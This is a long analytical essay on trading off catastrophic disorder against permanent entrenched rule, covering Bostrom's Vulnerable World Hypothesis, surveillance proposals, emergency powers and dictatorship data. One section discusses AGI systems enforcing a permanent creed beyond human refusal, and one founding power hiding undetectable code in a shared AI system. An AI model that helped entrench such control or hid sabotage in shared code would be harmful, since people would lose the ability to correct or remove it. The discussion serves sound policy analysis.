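Changing motives would do little to reduce type 1 risk. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people used it, and that the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 people are willing to use it, devastation is certain. Persuading half of them not to would prevent it only if the number needed is above 5,000, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom reasons similarly and suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut type 1 risk by 5 or 10%. Motives matter more in type 2a, where winning over a few governments could be enough. The ability to strike first safely would be far less alarming between countries that get on as well as Finland and Sweden.

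That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom argues that general protection needs both. A government that watches its citizens perfectly can still launch a first strike, and a treaty can't stop a lone bomb-maker unless the government where he lives can find him. Some dangers require both measures. If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom thinks having both would deal with most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing. Neither would do much about type 0, since a world government could also approve the fatal experiment.

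### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of what else a government could do with the system.

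Bostrom does not estimate what the Panopticon would cost today. He says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have been about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1% of unadjusted GDP. He thinks savings on ordinary crime could plausibly cover the cost.

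Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in 2019 would have meant at least 7,700 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the tags stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. That would be horrific, but civilisation would probably survive. The Panopticon seems most justified against worse threats, such as a pandemic that killed billions. But if each of these people could start one, even a system that stopped 99.99% of them would have roughly an even chance of missing at least one.

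The surveillance system would also take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could switch it on. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

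### What the argument claims and concedes

Bostrom claims that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of disasters, and that this is a considerable reason in their favour. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the hypothesis is, so someone who thinks the hypothesis half as likely should give the reason about half the weight. It supports only the powers to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle conflicts between states that could end in devastation. Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against.

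Bostrom is less demanding about who should hold these powers. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he writes, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency. Russell wanted something similar from the United States in 1945, and both proposals raise the worry of what the superpower would do afterwards.

Popular accounts tend to drop Bostrom's qualifications. Futurism reported that he told a TED audience there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" to both measures, but also summed him up as preferring constant surveillance to the end of civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković criticises the proposals but defends Bostrom against misreading, noting that he proposes more drastic measures only for greater threats.

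Bostrom concedes serious harms. Stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed that everything they did was on record might become bland and cautious. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, that "could be game over for political progress", because the regime might lock itself in by never letting anyone try an alternative.

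Stronger policing at home might even increase chaos abroad. A country that built the Panopticon alone could protect itself from lone killers but become more dangerous to its neighbours. The bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Bostrom thinks better surveillance could help countries verify arms treaties, but he finds it equally plausible that surveillance would worsen type 2a vulnerabilities on balance if countries had no reliable way to settle their disputes.

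### Whether the urn holds a black ball

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an early version of Bostrom's argument, he noted that many people in technology believe small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but said he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He later added that the writer Kevin Kelly had said a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had calculated that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. Kelly's claim is hard to check, since a pilot today can crash a full airliner, but an arsonist in an ancient city might have killed as many people.

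This evidence counts against a steady trend, but a black ball could arrive without one. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would have no warning in their records before somebody learned enough chemistry to light the sand, and the fire would then consume everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a danger could stay hidden until people understood enough to cause it.

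Maxwell Tabarrok, who defends rapid technological progress, has tried to use the number of past inventions to put an upper limit on the risk that a new one destroys humanity. He estimates that humanity has survived between 220 million and 1 billion inventions. On the higher figure, a risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion per invention would have given humanity an even chance of surviving until now. But at that rate the next billion inventions would also carry an even chance of disaster, and Tabarrok calculates that, if present growth continues, there might be 3 billion a year in two centuries. The chance of surviving one such year would be about 12%. These risks are upper limits, not estimates, but they show that a long safe record is compatible with a large future risk, as it is with nuclear war.

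In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson also suspects that unlikely disasters make bad policy, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. This worry is harder to answer than his other one. Some extreme scenarios favor more government and others favor less, and nobody knows how to weigh them against one another. He also objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but passes over its costs as already familiar, when there may be unfamiliar costs too. Bostrom can fairly reply that he is offering one consideration among many, but then his paper cannot settle whether preventing chaos should come first.

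### The dangers of a world surveillance state

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall, so even people who care only about that risk should oppose it. To prevent disasters for centuries, the state would have to stay in power. That would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any invention that might create a rival class, like the merchants and industrialists who once challenged Europe's landowners. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Interest groups could capture it, as they have captured farm policy in most countries. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of people to resist, and killing them all would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

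Much of Tabarrok's argument is convincing. A world government that could ban a weapon might not do so, and the incentive to stay in power affects well-meaning rulers too. But his historical evidence is about massacres by states that had foreign rivals, and no state has ever ruled the world, so whether a world state would kill more people or fewer is a guess. He also does not estimate how many disasters such a state would prevent, which he would need to do to show that total risk would rise.

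Tabarrok's alternative is to invent faster and in more fields at once. He suggests that each dangerous technology has an antidote: cheap vaccines or better masks for engineered viruses, and stronger buildings or scattered settlements for bombs that are easy to make. The more technologies people develop together, the more likely it is that an antidote arrives before the danger or alongside it. But an invention protects nobody until it has been made and distributed, and a vaccine may have to reach billions of people to counter a virus released only once. Tabarrok replies that only something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger counts as an antidote. His argument is then valid, but it assumes that such antidotes exist, just as Bostrom's description of type 1 assumes that by default they do not. They disagree about what future technology will be like, and neither has much evidence.

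Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which surveillance slides into totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so increases type 1 and type 2a risks. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. The earlier calculation also weakens his argument. If halving the number of willing attackers reduces the risk only slightly, then doubling the number also makes little difference, whereas surveillance that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 has a much larger effect. The circle would be more worrying if some of the newly radicalised people operated the surveillance system.

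### Surveillance with safeguards

Better design might reduce the danger of tyranny. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information they need. He thinks cryptography might make this possible but leaves open how well it would work in practice. Even a system that never went wrong might inspire other countries to build systems without the safeguards.

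Nielsen is extremely hesitant about the Panopticon and suspects there are alternatives, though he does not name them. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's and suppress catastrophic risks. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet abuses seem rare. Most surveillance agencies have also had little outside oversight and no real competition, so there should be room to improve on them.

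Apple's restraint is weak evidence here, because Apple cannot arrest anyone and its customers can leave. A system meant to stop people who can't be deterred by punishment would need to use force quickly. Nielsen himself says that surveillance tends towards monopoly.

Dividing control is more promising. Suppose five bodies each have a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands, and that a captured body would both help a tyrant and block action in an emergency. If one body runs the system alone, each danger has a 5% chance. If all five must agree, tyranny becomes very unlikely, but the chance that at least one body blocks a necessary response is 23%. If any three of the five are enough, both dangers fall to about 0.1%. With these invented numbers, the three-of-five rule reduces the risks of lock-in and chaos together. But this assumes the bodies fail independently, and a party or army that took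 over a country would probably try to capture all of them at once.

### Watching materials instead of people

Most of Bostrom's practical suggestions are much narrower than the Panopticon. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, track key equipment and make suppliers verify their customers. A tyrant who inherited these controls would know who had ordered DNA, which is much less useful to him than knowing what everyone says in private.

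Nuclear weapons show how well this can work. Nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium for a bomb, and states control its distribution. The other requirements are easier to meet. Nielsen calculates that a kilotonne's worth of electricity would cost only about $50,000, and he cites the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude device would need little more than plutonium, explosives and a few things from a hardware store. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a nuclear weapon, and preventing this has not required universal surveillance.

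Differential technological development has the same attraction, because a technology such as an air filter protects people without giving anyone power over them. But Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety, since much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. Tabarrok doubts that governments would slow the right technologies. He argues that a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop law-abiding power companies but have much less effect on North Korea. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help governments, but it could also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

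How far narrower measures can replace universal surveillance depends on the type of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Narrower measure | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1, scarce ingredients | Control of materials and equipment | Somebody finds a substitute |
| Type 1, common ingredients | Vaccines, filters and other defences | Attack stays cheaper or faster than defence |
| Type 2a | Arms inspections, and forces that can survive a first strike | A state hides weapons or refuses to take part |
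| Type 2b | Measuring the damage and penalising it afterwards | States refuse to join, or the damage appears too late |
| Type 0 | Review of risky experiments | The reviewers make the same mistake |

The dilemma is easiest to escape in type 2b. Bostrom says polluters can be held accountable after they emit, and that it does not matter if a few are missed. Countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, without monitoring individuals. In type 2a, inspectors need to watch arsenals rather than citizens. The difficulty is making a powerful state comply, either through something like Deudney's mutual restraints or through an authority strong enough to overrule everyone.

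The hard case is a type 1 technology that uses common ingredients and has no adequate defence. Controls on materials would fail, and only close surveillance of people would offer much protection, so reducing the risk of chaos would mean accepting a greater risk of lock-in. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible. Waiting for evidence of one could leave too little time to build the surveillance system, but building it in advance would create a lasting risk of tyranny even if the technology never appeared.

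## Which failure is harder to undo

The main argument for ranking lock-in as the worse risk is that it is harder to undo. A country can rebuild after a civil war or a plague if enough people survive, but it cannot vote out, overthrow or outlive a regime that has removed every means of change. This argument would justify tolerating a great deal of disorder before accepting a power that might become permanent.

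### The argument from irreversibility

The argument is strongest when the disorder is terrible but leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would destroy humanity's future.

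If a disaster killed all but 1% of the people alive today, about 80 million would survive. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would pass today's total in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, so even the slower recovery would take less than 1% of the time remaining. Survivors could also learn from the disaster. Ord points out that societies have done well by trial and error, because people can see how bad things have become and find the will to change them.

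However, the argument is appealing partly because lock-in is defined in a way that is bound to make it look less reversible than disorder in general. A government that passes a surveillance law creates only some chance of lock-in.

Even if humanity recovered from Parfit's war with survivors, 8 billion people would still be dead. Anyone willing to risk deaths on that scale to avoid a permanent regime must give great weight to people who will live thousands of years from now and be fairly sure that the regime really would be permanent.

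### An institution preserved by AGI

No regime has ever been permanent, so the argument that one could be depends on new technology. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build an institution that pursued them for at least millions of years.

If the winners of a world war wanted their creed to govern forever, they would first have to store it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, draws on the same work to explain why AGI would do this better than paper. Writing is currently the best way to tell future people what one values, but books get lost, and authors always leave something out. A computer can hold far more detail and repair damage with error-correcting codes, which add extra digits from which it can reconstruct corrupted ones. An AGI could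 also apply the creed to cases that the winners never imagined. A written constitution needs judges to do that, and each generation of judges has its own views.

The winners would then copy the system to many sites, so that no fire or bomb could destroy it. The copies could check one another against the original and restore an earlier state of any that had drifted. To enforce the creed, the winners would have AGI systems do most of the useful work, make the most important decisions and police the laws, so that no general or civil servant would be in a position to refuse an order.

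These steps would remove many of the usual causes of a regime's collapse. Rulers die and their heirs quarrel, but an AGI need not age, and Assadi adds that life-extending drugs might keep a human leader in office indefinitely. Younger generations stop believing what their grandparents did, but they could not change the goals of the machines that governed them. Regimes also fall behind foreign rivals, but the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because officials can apply the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than one that requires them to identify dangerous changes.

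Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show how an institution might keep power, but not how it would get it. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself. Without this demanding condition, their argument supports only the claim that permanent rule is possible.

### Competition that nobody controls

A future can also become permanent with nobody in charge. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nearly everyone ended up in a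 way of life that most of them would probably have rejected.

"Value erosion", a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is the possibility that competition of this kind permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. Assadi describes two ways it could become permanent. First, if technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that point could remain so indefinitely, since no new invention would displace them as industry displaced farming. Second, competition could change what people want. For example, if digital minds do most of the world's work and employers keep copying the ones most devoted to their jobs, the minds in charge might eventually care about little else. Even if they later gained the power to end the competition, they might not want to.

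The blogger Scott Alexander invented a simpler example, which an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum retells. Everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but no one dares to stop first. They are stuck because they cannot coordinate, even though the society has no tyrant and its members are equally free.

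An evolutionary future can therefore be both chaotic and locked in, even if the competitors never fight and only trade or reproduce. This is a problem for the argument from irreversibility, because keeping power dispersed could also have an irreversible outcome.

Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels and have not lost their independence. This seems to count against Assadi, who thinks such restrictions make countries less competitive. He replies that people can make these choices because they are rich and because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate less competitive societies. If growth stops and population keeps rising, incomes could fall back to subsistence, and slower technical change would give competition time to eliminate those societies. This is plausible but very speculative, and it would take ordinary human societies a long time,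 though digital minds that copied themselves could reach that point much faster.

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or such an advantage for defence that communities could ignore their competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of these, its probability must satisfy

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

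With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. Dismissing the danger therefore requires high confidence that at least one of the three safeguards will appear. But the calculation assumes that the danger follows if none of them does, and competition might instead settle into something tolerable. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He observes that evolution has produced much of what is good in the present world, but that fitness and goodness are different properties, so there is no reason to expect them always to go together.

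### Disorder without recovery

Disorder can also end in extinction, or in a collapse that survivors cannot reverse. Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilisation and must live as foragers. The 80 million survivors of Parfit's war might be in this position if the war had also destroyed the soils and climate that farming needs.

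In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He treats all three as ways of "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In this sense, extinction is the most complete lock-in. A fair comparison therefore sets temporary disorder against temporary tyranny, or extinction against permanent tyranny. The argument from irreversibility reaches its conclusion by comparing temporary disorder with permanent tyranny.

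The argument still has some use when one danger is harder to undo than the other. A city that must choose between more burglary and a police force that nobody can dismiss should put up with the burglary. But if thousands of groups could each release a virus that kills everyone, the argument gives no reason to leave them alone, because extinction would be as permanent as any tyranny.

Fear of irreversible mistakes can also be dangerous. Ord warns in the interview with Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach in trying to protect people, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone noticing. His warning applies both to officials guarding against engineered plagues and to activists who block every new public power because it might last.

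### Dystopia compared with extinction

If both failures can be permanent, which is worse depends largely on the kind of dystopia. Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, such as the society of electric shocks, from those that some people enforce on the rest, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and those that most of the inhabitants want. Bostrom's example of the last kind is a brilliant civilisation of digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. If wellbeing requires consciousness, no one's life there could go well or badly, and in that respect it would be neither better nor worse than extinction.

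For other dystopias, the answer depends on the moral theory. Total utilitarians add up the wellbeing in all lives, so for them an empty future is worth zero. Suppose 99 out of every 100 people in a permanent regime have lives worth 1 unit each, and the hundredth lives in torment worth −50. The total for every 100 people is 49, so total utilitarians would rank this regime above extinction. If the torment is worth −150, the total is −51 and they would rank extinction higher.

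Some philosophers think there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. On a simple version of this asymmetry, the tormented hundredth person counts against the regime and the other 99 do not make up for it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes an argument that the asymmetry does not imply that nobody should have children, even though any child might be miserable. Views that give priority to preventing suffering are likely to imply that a cruel regime is worse than an empty world. Other people value the survival of humanity and its projects for their own sake, and might prefer even a fairly harsh regime to the end of all art, science and family life.

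The table compares three permanent regimes with extinction but leaves out the deaths that extinction would involve, which are a further reason to avoid it.

| Ethical view | Comfortable but mediocre | Mostly comfortable, with a tormented minority | Miserable for nearly everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism | Better than extinction | Depends on the numbers | Worse |
| Simple asymmetry | About equal | Worse | Worse |
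| Suffering-focused ethics | Perhaps worse | Worse | Worse |
| Survival valued for its own sake | Better | Probably better | Depends on how much survival counts |

The comparison depends on how much humanity could have achieved. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 units, a comfortable but mediocre one 10, and extinction 0. Settling for the mediocre future would lose 990 units, nearly as much as extinction. The EA Forum entry similarly says that under classical utilitarianism, a world where everyone lives as well as the luckiest people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia if it could never improve. A permanently cruel regime worth −1,000 would lose 2,000 units, twice as much as extinction.

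Permanent tyranny is worse than extinction only if it contains a great deal of suffering, or if a person's ethics gives suffering special weight. Views differ on whether a regime that merely held people back would be a catastrophe or a disappointment. People who consider lock-in worse than extinction should therefore say how cruel they expect the regime to be, and why the cruelty would last once its rulers had nobody left to fear.

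### Doubts about permanence

Even a very reliable institution might not last for ever. If its chance of failing were one in 10,000 every year, which is far better than any known government has managed, it would have a 50% chance of falling within about 6,900 years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly failure rate of about one in 1.4 million.

This affects the argument from irreversibility. A tyranny of 6,900 years would be dreadful, but it would last only 50% longer than the 4,600-year recovery from Parfit's war. If "permanent" regimes are likely to fall within several thousand years, the two failures differ much less in how hard they are to undo.

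One reason to expect failure is internal decay. Assadi cites Hanson's idea of "rot": living bodies, legal systems, software and firms all seem to deteriorate with age, and a world government without competitors might do so too. Caplan's point about stagnation partly answers this, since a regime with no rivals can perform badly for a long time. Resetting the machines would also undo some kinds of decay. But a reset would not help if the rules no longer suited the world, for instance because the regime had used up a mineral its founders assumed would always be plentiful.

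Outside shocks are another threat. With copies at many sites, the institution would be better protected against an asteroid or a volcano than any past government was, provided enough industry survived to repair the machines. It might be less protected against an unfamiliar civilisation. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition would return each time civilisations from different planets met.

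Factions could also destroy the institution from within, or capture it. Whoever has the power to reset a drifting machine can also use it to rewrite the creed. The founders might try to solve this by building the AGI together, so that no single group controls it. But one of the founding powers could hide code in the shared system that expert reviewers would miss, much as entrants tried to do in a 2015 programming competition. The Underhanded C Contest and the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked them to write software for nuclear warhead inspections that would look sound to expert reviewers but accept fakes. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

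The least certain premise is technical. Comparing a stored program with the original shows whether the digits have changed, but an unchanged program might still behave in ways its founders did not intend when circumstances change. Assadi doubts that AI systems resembling today's would understand their own code much more easily than people understand their brains. If Assadi is right, the copies could confirm that they were identical but not whether they all shared a flaw. Better methods of inspection may solve this problem.

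These doubts make permanent rule seem less likely, but they don't make it safe to try. A regime could do enormous harm in a thousand years, and its fall might bring chaos if people had long since handed control of their food supply and weapons to the machines. The same doubts apply to value erosion, since a new religion, a new invention or an alliance of discontented people might interrupt competition that had seemed endless.

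### Good, temporary and narrow lock-in

Lock-in would be easier to accept if it preserved something good. Some permanent rules look attractive, such as a ban on slavery that no future majority could repeal. Assadi points out that AGI might let humanity choose its future, which competition would otherwise determine. On this view, a decent world order that nobody can overturn would protect people from tyranny, value erosion and home-made plagues at once.

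It is hard to know what is good enough to make permanent. In 1787 John Adams, later the second American president, predicted that his country's institutions would last for thousands of years. He added that if they began wrongly, people "will never be able to return, unless it be by accident". The constitution written that year protected slavery, and Americans ended slavery only because they could still change the constitution. A sincere and enlightened founder today might make a similarly large mistake without knowing it. Assadi notes that moral views may converge as people learn more. If they do, a founder who waits will know better what to preserve.

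A temporary lock-in might give people time to think carefully about what they want, in something like the "Long Reflection" that Ord hopes will follow the present dangerous period. An institution could keep the peace and prevent anyone from seizing power for, say, 200 years, and then dissolve. AGI could in principle make the end date credible, because a machine that faithfully pursues its goals for a million years would also switch itself off after 200 if that were one of its goals.

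Any machines reliable enough to be trusted to obey an end date would also be reliable enough to support permanent rule. Anyone who expected to lose when the institution dissolved would have 200 years to find a way to delete the date. And if competition had shaped people's values during that time, or the institution had controlled what they learned, they might vote to keep the institution. A temporary institution is safer than a permanent one, but it still needs somebody outside it who can make it end.

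A narrower form of lock-in would fix only a few prohibitions, such as bans on weapons that could kill billions and on armies that answer to one person, and leave everything else open to change. This seems the most defensible form, since its purpose is to keep other choices available. It would still need an enforcer strong enough to stop secret weapons everywhere, the difficulty Craig raised against Deudney.

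### Keeping options open

Uncertainty about all these questions is a reason to avoid irreversible steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes several proposals of this sort, including spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and between those countries. If one government went bad, others would still have the means to resist it. But the proposals would also give more parties dangerous capabilities, so they reduce the risk of lock-in while somewhat increasing the risk of chaos.

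Delay can be risky. If competition is already changing what people value, each year of delay makes it harder to choose on the basis of present values. Fast technical change could also leave very little time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as quickly, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. Governments under such pressure may seize whatever powers are available, so they need to agree beforehand on limits and end dates for those powers.

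Assadi thinks promoting coordination between independent powers may be a better way to stop value erosion than promoting a world government, because it carries less risk of global tyranny. He borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the scheme themselves and could have changed it at any time.

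The fishers had an easier task than anyone trying to control nuclear bombs or engineered plagues, because they could easily see whether a neighbour was in the wrong place, and one day's cheating would not have wiped out the fish.

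## Emergency powers and whether disorder leads to entrenched rule

A state of emergency lets a government act quickly against disorder by giving the executive extra powers for a time, usually by suspending some rights and weakening the checks that parliament and the courts provide. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that about 90% of constitutions provide for one, and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. This record allows a rough test of the links that Harris and Schmachtenberger assert between disorder and entrenched rule. If disorder leads to entrenched rule, democracies should decay more often under emergency rule, and if entrenched rule also leads to disorder, dictatorships should often end violently.

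### Emergencies and democratic decline

The most direct evidence on the first link comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on choices in the data or the analysis.

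*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes how researchers used ratings of each country's democracy to find 54 cases of substantial erosion or outright breakdown. The ratings came from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that draws on more than 3,000 country experts. They then matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences on democracy, including economic development and inequality.

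The 75% increase applies to a small baseline risk. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The article also reports that 86% of democracies collapsed once an emergency coincided with a significant decline. That figure covers only countries already in decline, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in dictatorship.

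Lührmann and Rooney think declaring an emergency helps would-be autocrats because it looks lawful. A coup might provoke an uprising, but a president who invokes the constitution can argue that he shouldn't have to respect legislative limits while the country is under attack. In Turkey, their main example, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, which let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Even if an autocrat later loses power, the new leaders may keep his powers because they find them useful.

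It is much harder to show that the state of emergency caused the decline. *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) finds that major government crises, riots and revolutions are the events most likely to trigger a state of emergency. Any of these could damage a democracy even if the government took no special powers.

Leaders' ambitions could also produce the whole pattern. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 elected leaders want to become dictators. Each of these 100 has a 20% chance of damaging democracy, and each of the other 900 has a 2% chance, whether or not they declare an emergency. Sixty of the would-be dictators and 270 of the other leaders declare one. Democracy would then decline under 5.3% of the leaders who declared emergencies and 3.1% of those who did not. The first figure is about 70% higher, even though the emergencies had no effect.

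Lührmann and Rooney do not claim to have settled this question. Their 2019 version compares emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. If the crisis itself does the damage, preventing disorder also protects democracy. If the emergency powers do it, there is a trade-off between using them to contain disorder and protecting democracy. If ambitious leaders are to blame, neither link may be very strong, and voters should worry mainly about whom they elect.

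Formal emergencies may not be the most important route from disorder to entrenched rule. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy, through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and populist politics. While warning that the supposed link from terrorism to democratic decline lacks robust evidence, it tentatively concludes that the second and third matter most. A study of declared emergencies would miss much of their effect, as well as governments that gather similar powers without declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Indian president, acting for Narendra Modi's government, issued so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

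### The pandemic

COVID-19 is a cleaner test in one respect, because nearly every government faced the same danger at about the same time and few leaders had any part in causing it. Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 125 national governments that declared an emergency over it.

Deciding which of them went too far requires a standard, but scholars had not worked out what democracy requires during an emergency, according to *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021). V-Dem's researchers therefore built an index that scored each country from 0 to 3 on seven types of violation and added up the scores (V-Dem Institute, 2020). This makes countries easy to compare, but it lets several minor violations count as much as one serious one.

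The early results were fairly reassuring. In *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding*, Edgell, Grahn and colleagues (2020) found in June that most democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones. The worst problems concerned media freedom, limits on the legislature, and abusive or discriminatory enforcement. A year later, in *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) reported that violations across 144 countries had tended to come early and had declined over time, although they remained high in Asia and the Pacific and in the Middle East and North Africa.

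Most elected governments took extraordinary powers in 2020 and did not use them to end democracy, which is evidence against the view that emergency powers reliably entrench whoever holds them. But fewer violations do not show how many of the powers lapsed. A government can stop enforcing a curfew while keeping the law that allows it, and a successor can use that law. Counting the powers that lapsed would require checking each country's statutes rather than scoring how its government behaved.

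### How dictatorships end

Evidence for the opposite link, from entrenched rule to disorder, is strongest for personalist dictatorships. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, examined the 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They call a regime personalist if one man controls policy and appointments and neither a ruling party nor the officer corps can restrain him. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was one. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and other forms of coercion ended more than 80% of personalist regimes.

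Personalist rulers have good reason to fight on, since 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party dictatorships. The last two columns of the table give a leader's chance of avoiding all three when the regime itself falls.

| Regime | Breakdowns involving coercion | Leader unharmed if a new dictatorship follows | Leader unharmed if democracy follows |
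| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalist | Over 80% | 16% | 36% |
| Dominant-party | Over 60% | 36% | 80% |
| Military | Under half | 37% | 63% |

Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers fare badly even when democracy follows, because their regimes leave behind no professional army or well-developed party that could enforce a promise of immunity. On this account, concentrating power in one person makes a violent end more likely, and the same lack of institutions makes it harder for anyone else to govern afterwards.

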